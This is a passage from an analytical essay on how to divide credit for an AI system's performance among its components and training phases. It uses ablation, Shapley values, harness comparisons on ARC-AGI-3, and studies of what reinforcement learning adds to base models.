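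Someone can still value one of these features for its own sake and use a structural test to measure how much of it a system has. Calling the result a measure of intelligence would be a choice of definition, and the experiments on Leela, Sokoban and the skull would give no one else a reason to adopt that definition.

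## Dividing credit among components

The owner of a chess program can read its code and watch the opening book, the evaluation function and the search at work, but this doesn't show how much credit each part deserves for the program's success. To find out, the owner can switch off the parts in different combinations and score how well the program plays each time, a method called ablation. The owner then needs a rule for turning the scores into credit, and reasonable rules give very different answers.

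### Three rules for one chess program

In this invented example, each version of the program plays 100 games against the same opponents, and its score is the number of games it wins.

| Parts switched on | Games won (invented) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Book | 0 |
| Evaluation | 20 |
| Search | 10 |
| Book and evaluation | 20 |
| Book and search | 10 |
| Evaluation and search | 70 |
| All three | 100 |

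The book alone soon runs out of moves. The evaluation and the search each do badly alone too, but together they win 70 games. Adding the book wins another 30, but only when both other parts are present to exploit the good positions it reaches.

The simplest rule credits each part with the wins it gets by itself, which is 0 for the book, 20 for the evaluation and 10 for the search. Ablation studies more often credit each part with the wins lost when it is removed. Removing the evaluation function cuts the complete program's wins from 100 to 10, so the evaluation gets 90. By the same rule, the search gets 80 and the book 30.

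A part's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the parts. Three parts have six possible orders. The book adds 30 wins in the two orders where it comes last and none in the other four, so it gets 60 ÷ 6 = 10. The evaluation gets (20 + 20 + 20 + 60 + 90 + 90) ÷ 6 = 50, and the search gets (10 + 10 + 10 + 50 + 80 + 80) ÷ 6 = 40.

| Rule | Book | Evaluation | Search | Total |
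|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance alone | 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Loss on removal | 30 | 90 | 80 | 200 |
| Shapley value | 10 | 50 | 40 | 100 |

Performance alone leaves 70 wins unassigned because it ignores wins that need more than one part. Loss on removal assigns 200 wins when there are only 100, because it counts a win that needs two parts twice and a win that needs all three parts three times. The three rules would agree if the number of wins each part added did not depend on which other parts were switched on.

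The Shapley credits add up to the program's actual score, but they aren't right for every purpose. An owner who deletes the book will lose 30 wins, although its credit is only 10. A programmer who uses the evaluation function in a program without a search should expect 20 wins from it, not the 50 it is credited with. The Shapley value is a way to define fair shares, and applying it to pieces of code needs a separate argument.

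### The axioms behind the Shapley value

The usual argument is that no other rule satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Lloyd Shapley proved this in 1953 for players who earn a reward together. In his formula, the credit of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of parts, v(S) is the score with only the parts in S switched on, |S| is the number of parts in S, and the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the parts in S come before i in a random order. The book changes the score only when the evaluation and the search are both on. The set containing those two parts has probability 2! × 0! ÷ 3! = 1/3, so the book's credit is a third of 30 wins, or 10.

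*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the four conditions, or axioms, for the case where a system with every part switched off scores zero:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the score of the whole system.
- Symmetry: two parts that make the same difference in every combination get the same credit.
- Null player: a part that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the score is the sum of two scores, each part's credit is the sum of its credits for the two.

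The chess program shows why only one division of credit satisfies these conditions. Of its 100 wins, the evaluation achieves 20 alone, the search achieves 10 alone, 40 need both, and 30 need the evaluation, the search and the book. The null player axiom gives a part no credit for wins that don't need it. Symmetry and efficiency require the parts that are needed to share the credit equally, and additivity lets us add up the shares. The evaluation gets 20 + 40/2 + 30/3 = 50, the search gets 10 + 20 + 10 = 40, and the book gets 10.

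Additivity has practical advantages. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) gives the example of hospitals that use the same neural network but cannot share patient data. Each hospital can calculate the credits on its own cases, and someone else can add them up.

Additivity is the most doubtful of the Shapley axioms when the credit being divided is for intelligence. Suppose one part adds ten points on a chess test and nothing on nine other tests, while another adds one point on each of the ten. If neither interacts with other parts and the tester adds up the scores, both get a credit of 10. Someone who thinks intelligence involves breadth, as Legg and Hutter do, might want to give more credit to the part that helps on every test. The tester can reward breadth by, for example, multiplying the scores instead of adding them. The Shapley formula can still divide credit for the product, but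 a part's credits on the separate tests no longer add up to its credit for the combined score.

Other critics focus on how parts interact. *Feature Importance* (2023), which examines Shapley values for the inputs of statistical models, asks why importance should be additive if the inputs interact, and what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a non-additive model in which every input gets an equal share of the result, whatever that input's value.

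Basteck and Huettner (2023) derive the Shapley value without assuming additivity. They instead require that no group of players can gain by shifting worth among its own subgroups or by being worth less. This gives business partners a good reason to adopt the rule, since they might otherwise manipulate the accounts. The parts of a chess program have no motive to do this, so the derivation gives a tester less reason to adopt the rule.

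### Counting two parts as one

Suppose the owner of the chess program decides to count the evaluation and the search as one "thinking" part, because neither is much use without the other. The book wins 0 games alone and adds 30 to the 70 that the thinking part wins without it, so the book's Shapley credit is (0 + 30) ÷ 2 = 15. Its credit has risen from 10 although the program hasn't changed, because the 30 wins that need every part are now split between two parts instead of three.

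Dividing a part has the opposite effect. Suppose the owner lists the search as two parts, one that generates moves and one that compares the results, and neither does anything without the other. Together they now receive credit for about 52 wins instead of 40, while the evaluation's credit falls from 50 to about 41. The search now receives more credit than the evaluation only because the owner listed it as two parts.

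Loss on removal is more stable, because the program wins 30 fewer games without the book however the owner divides up the rest. But the definition of a part still matters, since the loss from removing "the search" depends on which lines of code are counted as part of it.

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) criticises a method that calculates credit in a neural network one layer at a time rather than for the network as a whole. This makes the results depend on how the network's parameters are arranged, so the method can give the same inputs different credit in two networks that compute the same function.

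Handwritten programs at least come with files and functions that their programmers meant as units, but in a trained network a researcher could treat single neurons, groups of neurons or whole layers as the parts. Any credit given to a part therefore needs to be reported with the full list of parts, much as a universal intelligence score needs to be reported with its reference machine.

### Breaking a microprocessor

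Ablation can mislead even when researchers know exactly what the parts are. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers had already reconstructed all the chip's connections from photographs, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it well enough to run classic video games. Because people already understand how the chip works, they could check the methods' findings against that knowledge.

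"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (Jonas and Kording, 2017) disabled each of the 3,510 transistors in a simulated MOS 6502 chip in turn and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others, and a few of these mattered for only one. A neuroscientist using the same method might wrongly conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong is specialized for that game.

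Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two bits, and one game happens to need an operation that the other two don't. Many other games might also need a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs among these three. They think the experiment would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one kind of sum, because damaging transistors would then have helped identify the circuit for that operation.

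The results also illustrate the problem with treating the loss from removing a part as that part's share of the credit. Each of the 1,560 critical transistors would get full credit for all three games. A transistor whose removal changes nothing, meanwhile, may still do useful work. Suppose a chess program has two identical evaluation functions and needs only one of them. Each would get zero credit because the program plays just as well without it, yet removing both would ruin the program. Tests that disable one part at a time cannot detect such backups. The Shapley value gives the two copies equal, nonzero credit, because it averages over the orders in which parts could be added, and each copy contributes whenever it is added before the other.

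Even perfect Shapley values for all 3,510 transistors would only measure how much each transistor matters for starting three games. They would not explain how the chip works, for example by showing that some of the transistors form an adder.

### Neurons, experts and agents

Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) introduced the Shapley value to this kind of research in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*. Their method disables many combinations of a network's elements rather than one element at a time. They applied it to a model of a nervous system and to data from experiments that temporarily disabled parts of a real one.

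The main obstacle to computing Shapley values is the number of combinations. Three parts have 8 combinations, but 30 parts have over a billion. Ghorbani and Zou estimated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, an image-recognition network, by averaging each filter's contribution over random orders. (A filter is a group of units that each respond to the same visual pattern.) They stopped sampling a filter once it was clearly inside or outside the top group. To disable a filter, they fixed its output at its average value, so that it carried no information about the picture.

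Removing the 10 filters with the highest credits reduced the network's accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8 per cent. Removing 20 filters at random made no difference. This is good evidence that the method finds filters the network needs, but not that these filters contain most of the network's ability. A filter that every later calculation relies on would also receive high credit, even if it contained little of that ability itself.

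Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers of eight "experts". The experts are sub-networks, and the model chooses which ones process each piece of text. They measured how much each of the 256 experts contributed to arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. One expert in the first layer was important for all three tasks. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16 per cent from 87.8 per cent, but removing the other seven experts in that layer hardly affected performance.

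They then tested the model on school mathematics problems, of which it normally solved about 65 per cent. Accuracy rose slightly when they removed the expert that had contributed least to arithmetic. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts, more than a quarter of the total, reduced accuracy by only 14 per cent, and removing a single highly ranked expert reduced it by about as much.

Networks with the same ability can also differ in how much that ability depends on a few neurons. Dixit and colleagues trained small networks of 200 neurons to recognise handwritten digits, all with over 90 per cent accuracy. Some were trained with a penalty on large weights. Removing the 40 most important neurons reduced these networks to chance accuracy, but a network trained without the penalty still got half the digits right. A tester who measured only the original accuracy would have missed this difference.

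Researchers now also calculate credit for the parts of language-model agents, systems in which software prompts a model repeatedly and lets it use tools such as a search engine. *AgentSHAP* (2025) calculates credit for each tool separately. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules, and tests all 16 combinations of original and replaced modules. Each replacement is the same module run by a small, weak model, Llama3-8b-instruct. The study replaces modules instead of removing them because an agent with no action module cannot do anything.

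The credit therefore measures how much better a module is than the weak model's version of it. In chess, removing the evaluation function might mean treating all unfinished positions as equal or just counting the pieces. If the program wins 75 games with a piece counter, removing the full evaluation function reduces its wins by 25 rather than 90. Both measurements are legitimate, but they compare the function with different substitutes.

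Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five components added to Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. Three components were mainly instructions for the model to plan, reason in steps or check its work. The other two gave it tools and a working memory. Liu used questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Scores on both run from 0 to 1.

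| Component | Shapley value, HotpotQA | Shapley value, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

The mathematics credits add up to 0.24, the score of the agent with all five components. But the agent scored 0.43 with only tools, structured reasoning and reflection. The Shapley value averages over all combinations, including many that nobody would use, so it is not a reliable guide to the best one.

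A negative credit for planning is hard to interpret as a share of intelligence, because it means that planning made the agent worse on average. The rest of the agent still deserves credit for what it achieved. Liu tested the full set of combinations on 100 questions per benchmark, so small values such as +0.004 may be noise. For HotpotQA, however, the 95 per cent confidence interval for planning is entirely below zero.

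Interactions mattered less overall than in the chess example. A simple model that gives each component a fixed effect accounted for about 92 per cent of the variation among the 32 HotpotQA scores, probably because tools made so much difference. The effects still changed with the language model. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the HotpotQA score by 0.072 with the 8-billion-parameter model and raised it by 0.072 with a 70-billion-parameter one. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the configurations Liu tested all scored almost the same.

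### A weak part or a badly used one

The change in the value of reflection suggests that a component's credit may depend on how well the rest of the system uses it. Yudkowsky raised a more general form of this problem in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, during his debate with Hanson.

He took from Steve Omohundro, another AI theorist, the idea that a well-designed mind balances its resources. If moving a little computing time from one task to another would improve its results, it would already have done so. Once no such improvement is left, the last unit of computing time is worth the same on every task, which gives the mind something like an internal currency.

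An outside observer cannot assume that a mind has reached this balance. If the mind treats one unit of memory as worth two units of processing time, it may be using its processing time badly. Yudkowsky concluded that the principle helps compare algorithms inside an AI whose resources are known to be in balance, but does not measure the power of the AI as a whole.

The same doubt applies to credit. If our chess program has one second per move and spends nine-tenths of it on a very detailed evaluation, the search will have too little time to look more than two moves ahead and will get little credit. The owner might conclude that searching matters little in chess, when this program just gives it too little time.

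The owner can check by moving a tenth of a second from the evaluation to the search and playing another 100 games. If the program wins more, the original division of time was poor, and the low credit partly reflected bad design. If moving time in either direction makes the program worse, the division is at least locally optimal. The total credits can still differ widely, because the check measures only the effect of the last fraction of a second, not of the time already spent. The check also requires control over the program's resources, which someone who can only watch a mind from the outside lacks.

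### GPT-6 Astra and its harness

The choice of rule mattered in practice in September 2026, when ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its set of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses. A harness is the software that manages what a model sees and remembers between moves. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's private reasoning between requests and condensed long histories into summaries. ARC Prize published the results for every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers.

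| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two figures most people quoted, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, are the best result for each harness, but they come from different effort levels. When both harnesses are compared at the same level, the gap between them ranges from 35.9 points at maximum effort to 80.5 points at low effort.

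OpenAI and ARC Prize interpret the gap differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" the benchmark and explained in a footnote that the harness changed two settings to match real-world use better, without targeting ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI had already made its case in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), a post about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in its products, so it regards the official conditions as an artificial handicap.

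ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses, which it treats as measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models under identical, minimal conditions. The model has all the information it needs there, but has to decide what to write down, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. The Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed.

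TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* was more critical. It pointed out that many reports had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's score and Astra's 62.7 per cent on that same harness.

That correction is right, but the gap does not show that 62.7 points belong to the model and the rest to the harness, because Astra and the Standard harness produced the 62.7 together. Neither harness can play without a model, so judged by performance alone, both would get zero. The Provider Adapter also supplies no knowledge of the games. It preserves reasoning that Astra produced a few moves earlier, and a player forced to forget their analysis after every move may do badly without being a bad player. But a player who knows this will happen can write better notes, so some of the missing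 points do count against the model.

The published table allows a small Shapley calculation, starting from the Standard harness with no reasoning effort (35.2 per cent) and ending with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort (98.6 per cent). Raising the effort first gains 27.5 points, and changing the harness then gains another 35.9. In the opposite order, the harness gains 61.5 points and the effort only 1.9. Averaging the two orders gives the harness 48.7 points of credit and the effort 14.7. If the starting point is low effort instead, where Astra oddly did worse than with none, the figures become 58.2 and 22.9. The calculation divides only the improvement from one setting to another, not the 35.2 points at the original starting point.

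A tester has to change the model to find out how much credit it deserves. Sol is the natural comparison, but its score on the hidden games with the Provider Adapter is missing. On the public games, OpenAI's settings raised Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. If 38.3 per cent stands in for the missing score, replacing Sol with Astra adds 54.9 points in the Standard harness and 60.3 with the Provider Adapter, an average of 57.6. Changing the harness adds an average of 33.2 points. These estimates are rough because the public games seem to be easier for Sol than the hidden ones. A lower stand-in would give Astra even more of the credit.

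So the harness explains more than half of the gain between two runs of Astra, and about a third of the gain from Astra's predecessor to Astra. Both figures are correct because they describe different comparisons. Other models may gain even more from a harness. Strands Agents claims that its own harness raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent.

### Whether intelligence belongs to the agent at all

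The calculations for Astra treat the model and its harness as two parts that each deserve some credit. *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) argues that looking for the model's own intelligence is a mistake. It defines intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and holds that only an agent together with its context has this disposition. The context may include tools, language, other agents and the physical surroundings.

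They compare this with an electric circuit made of a battery, a wire and a socket, which lights any bulb that someone screws in. No one or two of these parts can do this without the rest, so the disposition to light bulbs belongs to the whole circuit.

Barack and Jaegle's main example adapts a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, wants to get from his hotel to a museum in Manhattan. He turns at random but eventually arrives because the streets form a regular grid. Notto, who has the same illness but carries a notebook of directions, gets there much faster. Wotto, who is also ill, loses his phone on a walk in the woods and cannot find his way back to his car. Otto and Wotto have equally poor memories and no aids, yet only Otto can navigate. Barack and Jaegle conclude that the streets are part of the system that navigates.

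They oppose the standard view in AI and psychology, which is that intelligence is a general capacity an individual takes from one context to another, and that different individuals can be compared on a single scale. Legg and Hutter's definition is an example.

A supporter of the standard view can accept everything that happens to Otto and Wotto, since nobody disputes that performance depends on circumstances. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but carbon dioxide isn't part of the plant. Perhaps the streets are likewise just a condition under which Otto's ability can be observed.

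Barack and Jaegle raise this objection and call it "profound". They answer by including only those parts of the context that a particular type of task requires. Otto needs oxygen for everything he does, so it doesn't count as part of the system that navigates, but the street grid does. But the agent is also present in every task, so the rule would seem to exclude it too. They reply that asking which surroundings to include already assumes an agent. That is reasonable, but it gives the agent a special status that their argument was supposed to question.

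Applied to Astra, the rule has the strange result of excluding the Provider Adapter from the intelligent system, although the adapter changes the score enormously. The adapter preserves reasoning in the same way for any long task, which makes it more like oxygen than like the street grid. A harness written specifically for ARC-AGI-3 would count as part of the system, even if it helped less.

Barack and Jaegle also conclude that intelligence is incommensurable, meaning that nobody can sensibly compare agents that live in different contexts. They imagine Fred, a master maker of stone axes, and George, who in the year 3000 pushes buttons in an automated factory and produces far more tools than Fred could. Fred may seem more intelligent, since George's machines run without him. Swapping their places would not be a fair test, because each would then be in a world he had never learned to deal with.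 Barack and Jaegle point to research in which animals often failed to show their abilities in laboratories that were nothing like their natural surroundings. OpenAI makes the same kind of argument in its complaint about the Standard harness.

That is a good reason to distrust a comparison in a single context, but testers can still put both agents in several contexts, including the one each is used to, and see whether one does better throughout. Astra beat Sol by a wide margin in the Standard harness, which was unfamiliar to both, and probably also did so with the memory features OpenAI had designed for them. If the ranking stays the same across contexts, the simplest explanation is that the agents differ in something they carry from one context to another. If it reverses when the harness changes, the tester should report a score for each combination of model and harness, and has no basis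 for calling either model more intelligent.

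## Dividing credit among design, training and use

Phases such as design, training and use differ from components because they happen in a fixed order and each starts from the result of the previous one. A tester can switch off a chess program's search to see what it contributes, but the training is already over and remains only as a set of numbers in the evaluation function. To find out what it contributed, the tester has to repeat the program's development without training or find a copy saved before training began.

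### Stored and present optimisation

A system can find a good action by comparing alternatives when a problem arrives, as our program's search does, or by using the results of earlier comparisons, as the opening book does. Theorists call the second method amortised optimisation, because the earlier work is done once and used many times. An evaluation function is more general than a book of separate answers, because its numbers, selected in training because they worked in some positions, also apply to positions that never came up.

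Stored optimisation takes a lot of computation to produce but little to use. Suppose training an evaluation function takes as much computation as a million long searches, and then lets the program find equally good moves with searches a hundredth as long. After about a million moves, or 25,000 games of 40 moves, the program will have saved as much computation as the training used. If the rules of chess change before then, much of the training may be wasted.

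Whether optimisation counts as stored depends on when use begins. A program might spend the night before a match analysing its opponent's favourite openings, then look up the results during play. That analysis is stored optimisation if use begins with the match, but search during use if use begins the night before.

### Twenty bits from two phases

Suppose the program must choose four moves in a row, each from 32 options, and its opponent has only one legal reply each time. There are 32⁴ = 2²⁰ possible lines of play, about a million. The tester ranks these lines and scores the program in bits. Each additional bit means that half as many lines are at least as good as the one the program chose.

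In this invented case, the trained program without search finds one of the best 4,096 lines and scores 8 bits. An untrained program with search finds one of the best 32,768 and scores 5 bits. The trained program with search finds the best line and scores 20 bits. A program with neither training nor search scores 0.

| Order of counting | Credit for training | Credit for search |
|---|---|---|
| Training first (order of time) | 8 bits | 12 bits |
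| Search first | 15 bits | 5 bits |

Training alone achieves 8 bits and search alone achieves 5, so the other 7 of the 20 bits come from combining them. For example, a well-trained evaluation function might let the search discard bad lines early and focus on promising ones. The Shapley value averages each phase's contribution over the two orders in which they can be added, giving training 11.5 bits and search 8.5.

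The choice of unit also matters. Suppose the tester measures credit by the number of lines each phase rules out. If the tester counts training first, it rules out 1,044,480 lines and leaves 4,095 for the search to rule out. If the tester counts the search first, the search rules out 1,015,808. In either case, the phase counted first gets about 97 per cent or more of the credit.

### Whether the order of time settles the division

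One argument for giving training 8 bits and search 12 is that training came first. When the search began, the trained evaluation function already existed and the program could already score 8 bits. Averaging over orders makes sense for components, because an owner can switch them on in any order, but the program's phases happened in only one order.

Another advantage of counting in order of time is that a phase's credit does not depend on how the tester divides the rest of the history, because it is the score at the phase's end minus the score at its beginning. If training had two stages, reaching 6 bits and then 8, the stages would get 6 and 2, and the search would still get 12. Shapley credits, by contrast, can change when a tester lists one part as two.

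This rule fails to credit a phase that prepares for a later one but does not itself raise the score. A stone arch cannot stand until the last stone is in place, so the rule would credit the whole arch to the mason who lays that stone.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught small language models to transform strings of five digits. One operation moved the first digit to the end, and the other added three to the first digit and dropped any carry. The test problems required chains of two to four operations, including both kinds. Every model learned the first operation. Qu then varied three further stages: lessons in the second operation, 100 worked examples of chains, and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful answers more likely. The table shows how often one of the models, Qwen3-1.7B, solved new problems on the first attempt.

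| Further stages | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, or any one stage | 0% |
| Second operation and reinforcement learning | 0% |
| Worked examples and reinforcement learning | 0% |
| Second operation and worked examples | 6.4% |
| All three | 45.2% |

If credit is assigned in the order the stages took place, training on the second operation gets none, the worked examples get 6.4 points and reinforcement learning gets 38.8. But without training on the second operation, the final score would have been zero. Under the Shapley value, the first two stages get 16.1 points each and reinforcement learning gets 12.9, so reinforcement learning's share of the credit falls from 86 per cent to 29. These figures apply to one small model and an artificial task. Another model, Gemma-3-1B, went from 0 to 47.6 per cent without any worked examples, apparently because it had occasionally solved a few of the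 practice problems by itself.

The order in which the phases occur therefore justifies using the first division to record how much each phase added to what it received. An owner needs to know this when deciding whether to pay for the next phase. The order does not justify using the division to measure how much the final result depended on each phase. Someone planning a whole project has to compare complete histories with and without a given phase.

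### Go and chess with and without search

In AlphaGo Zero, a successor to the Go program AlphaGo, the order of phases is less simple than in the 20-bit example. Google DeepMind (2017) started it from random play and gave it no human games. A neural network suggested moves and predicted the winner, and a search used these predictions to choose better moves. According to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the program had chosen, which made the next search stronger. The search therefore ran during both training and matches, and the trained network stores results of earlier searches.

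*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 after 40 days of training, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee, an earlier version. A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Zero's rating measures the combined performance of its network and search.

Chess programs allow a cleaner comparison. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) used a tournament to rate several versions of Leela Chess Zero, the search-based engine Stockfish, and a new network trained on Stockfish's evaluations of moves.

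| Program | Search during the game | Elo in this tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Leela, move-proposing network only | No | 2292 |
| Leela, position-rating network only | No | 2418 |
| Leela, 400 search simulations per move | Yes | 2858 |
| New network, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2711 |

Assigning credit in order of time gives Leela's search 440 Elo points, the gap between the full program and its better network. By the usual Elo formula, the full program should score about 93 per cent against that network. Elo has no true zero, so only differences between ratings are meaningful, and the remaining 2,418 points can't be counted as the credit for training. To credit training, a tester would need the rating of an untrained network. To credit search before training, they would also need the rating of an untrained network with search.

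The new network shows how much optimisation developers can store in advance. Without search, it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games on Lichess, which uses a different scale from the tournament. In the tournament, it finished 412 points behind its teacher. Larger networks stored more, though with diminishing returns. A network with 9 million parameters was rated 2025, one with 136 million was rated 2259, and the largest was rated 2299. Even the largest did a little optimisation during the game, because it compared its scores for the legal moves before choosing one.

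Training can sometimes replace search. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that a chess-playing network called ChessLFM improved its rating from 1687 to 2001 when it used its own search, but its average time per move rose from 24 to 759 milliseconds. The paper also introduces three networks that do not search, and they scored between 48 and 60 per cent against ChessLFM with its search switched on. Training alone therefore made these networks about as strong as training and search together made ChessLFM.

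More search can also fail to make up for poor stored knowledge. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela, losing to Stockfish, built a fortress, a defensive position that the opponent cannot break. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and rated its own advantage at +7. A rating above +3 normally means a better than 99 per cent chance of winning, and Stockfish's rating stayed above that level for over 100 moves, but the game was a draw. Leela was searching too, so the most likely difference is that its network had learned to recognise fortresses.

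The strongest chess engines still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela from a computer-chess list, though these are not comparable with the tournament ratings above.

### What reinforcement learning adds to a base model

Developers of language models first train a base model to predict text, then often use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers disagree about whether this second phase teaches the model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

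Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning by letting them try each problem many times. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it at least once is

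1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts therefore has a 92 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics problems that were not used in training.

| Model | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 450 steps of reinforcement learning | 28.3% | 63.9% |

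Reinforcement learning nearly tripled success at the first attempt but slightly reduced the range of problems the model could solve at all. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The researchers also read solutions to the 25 hardest problems a base model had solved in one set. For 24 of them, at least one solution had valid reasoning, so lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' results. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to follow reasoning paths it could already find.

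Making 256 attempts is a crude search at the time of use, and reinforcement learning builds in some of the same benefits during training. This explains why the division of credit differs from that in the 20-bit example. If reinforcement learning is added first, it adds 18.1 points and the extra attempts add another 35.6. If the attempts are added first, they add 58.9 points and reinforcement learning then subtracts 5.2. Together the two add 23.3 points less than the sum of their separate gains because much of their benefit overlaps.

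The extra attempts help only if something can pick out the right answer. A user with no way to check 256 answers benefits little from the base model's 69.1 per cent, so for that user the improvement on the first attempt matters more.

Other results support Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Across several benchmarks, *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that models could solve fewer questions after training than before.

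*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model may have learned something new even if its score over 256 attempts falls. In a typical training run, the model makes eight attempts at each problem. If one of them succeeds, the model's success rate is probably already high enough to make success within 256 attempts almost certain. More practice on that problem cannot raise this score, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries and leave it unable to solve other problems. Training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised the score over 256 attempts above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

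The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can add a new ability comes from mazes. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) gave a model that processes images and text up to 512 attempts at each maze. The base model never solved mazes that needed at least five steps and two turns. Reinforcement learning extended its effective range from two steps to about six. The failures don't prove that the base model had no chance of solving the harder mazes, but an ability that never appears in 512 attempts has little practical use.

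*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how a model could gain such an ability without learning any new basic skill. Solving a long problem requires getting every step right, so small improvements at each step multiply. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its reliability to 90 per cent per step, it succeeds about 12 per cent of the time. Researchers could disagree about whether this is a new ability or an old one made more reliable.

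*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly made the models more likely to choose correct moves they already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5 per cent probability into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. Models that had seen more human games gained more from each tenfold increase in the computation used for reinforcement learning. Crediting each phase with the gains made during it would therefore credit reinforcement learning with some improvement that depends on the earlier training.

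A teacher's solutions can also extend the range of problems a model can solve, and part of the credit then belongs to the teacher. Common methods of reinforcement learning score each attempt against the others on the same problem, so if all of them fail, the model has nothing to learn from. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) added a few worked solutions from a teacher for problems at or just beyond the edge of a model's ability. Average success within 256 attempts rose 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Yue and colleagues likewise found that models learn to solve more problems when they train on a stronger model's solutions.

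Qu argues that whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities depends on the state of the base model, so there is no general answer. The evidence fits this view, since reinforcement learning can only reward successes that occur during practice, and the earlier phases of training largely determine which ones occur.

### Gains measured in training compute

Improvements made after training are hard to compare when each helps with different tasks. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) expresses each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which developers would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement. Suppose a model scores 40 per cent on a test, and a version trained with five times the computation scores 50 per cent. If giving the first model a web browser also raises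 its score to 50 per cent, the browser's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

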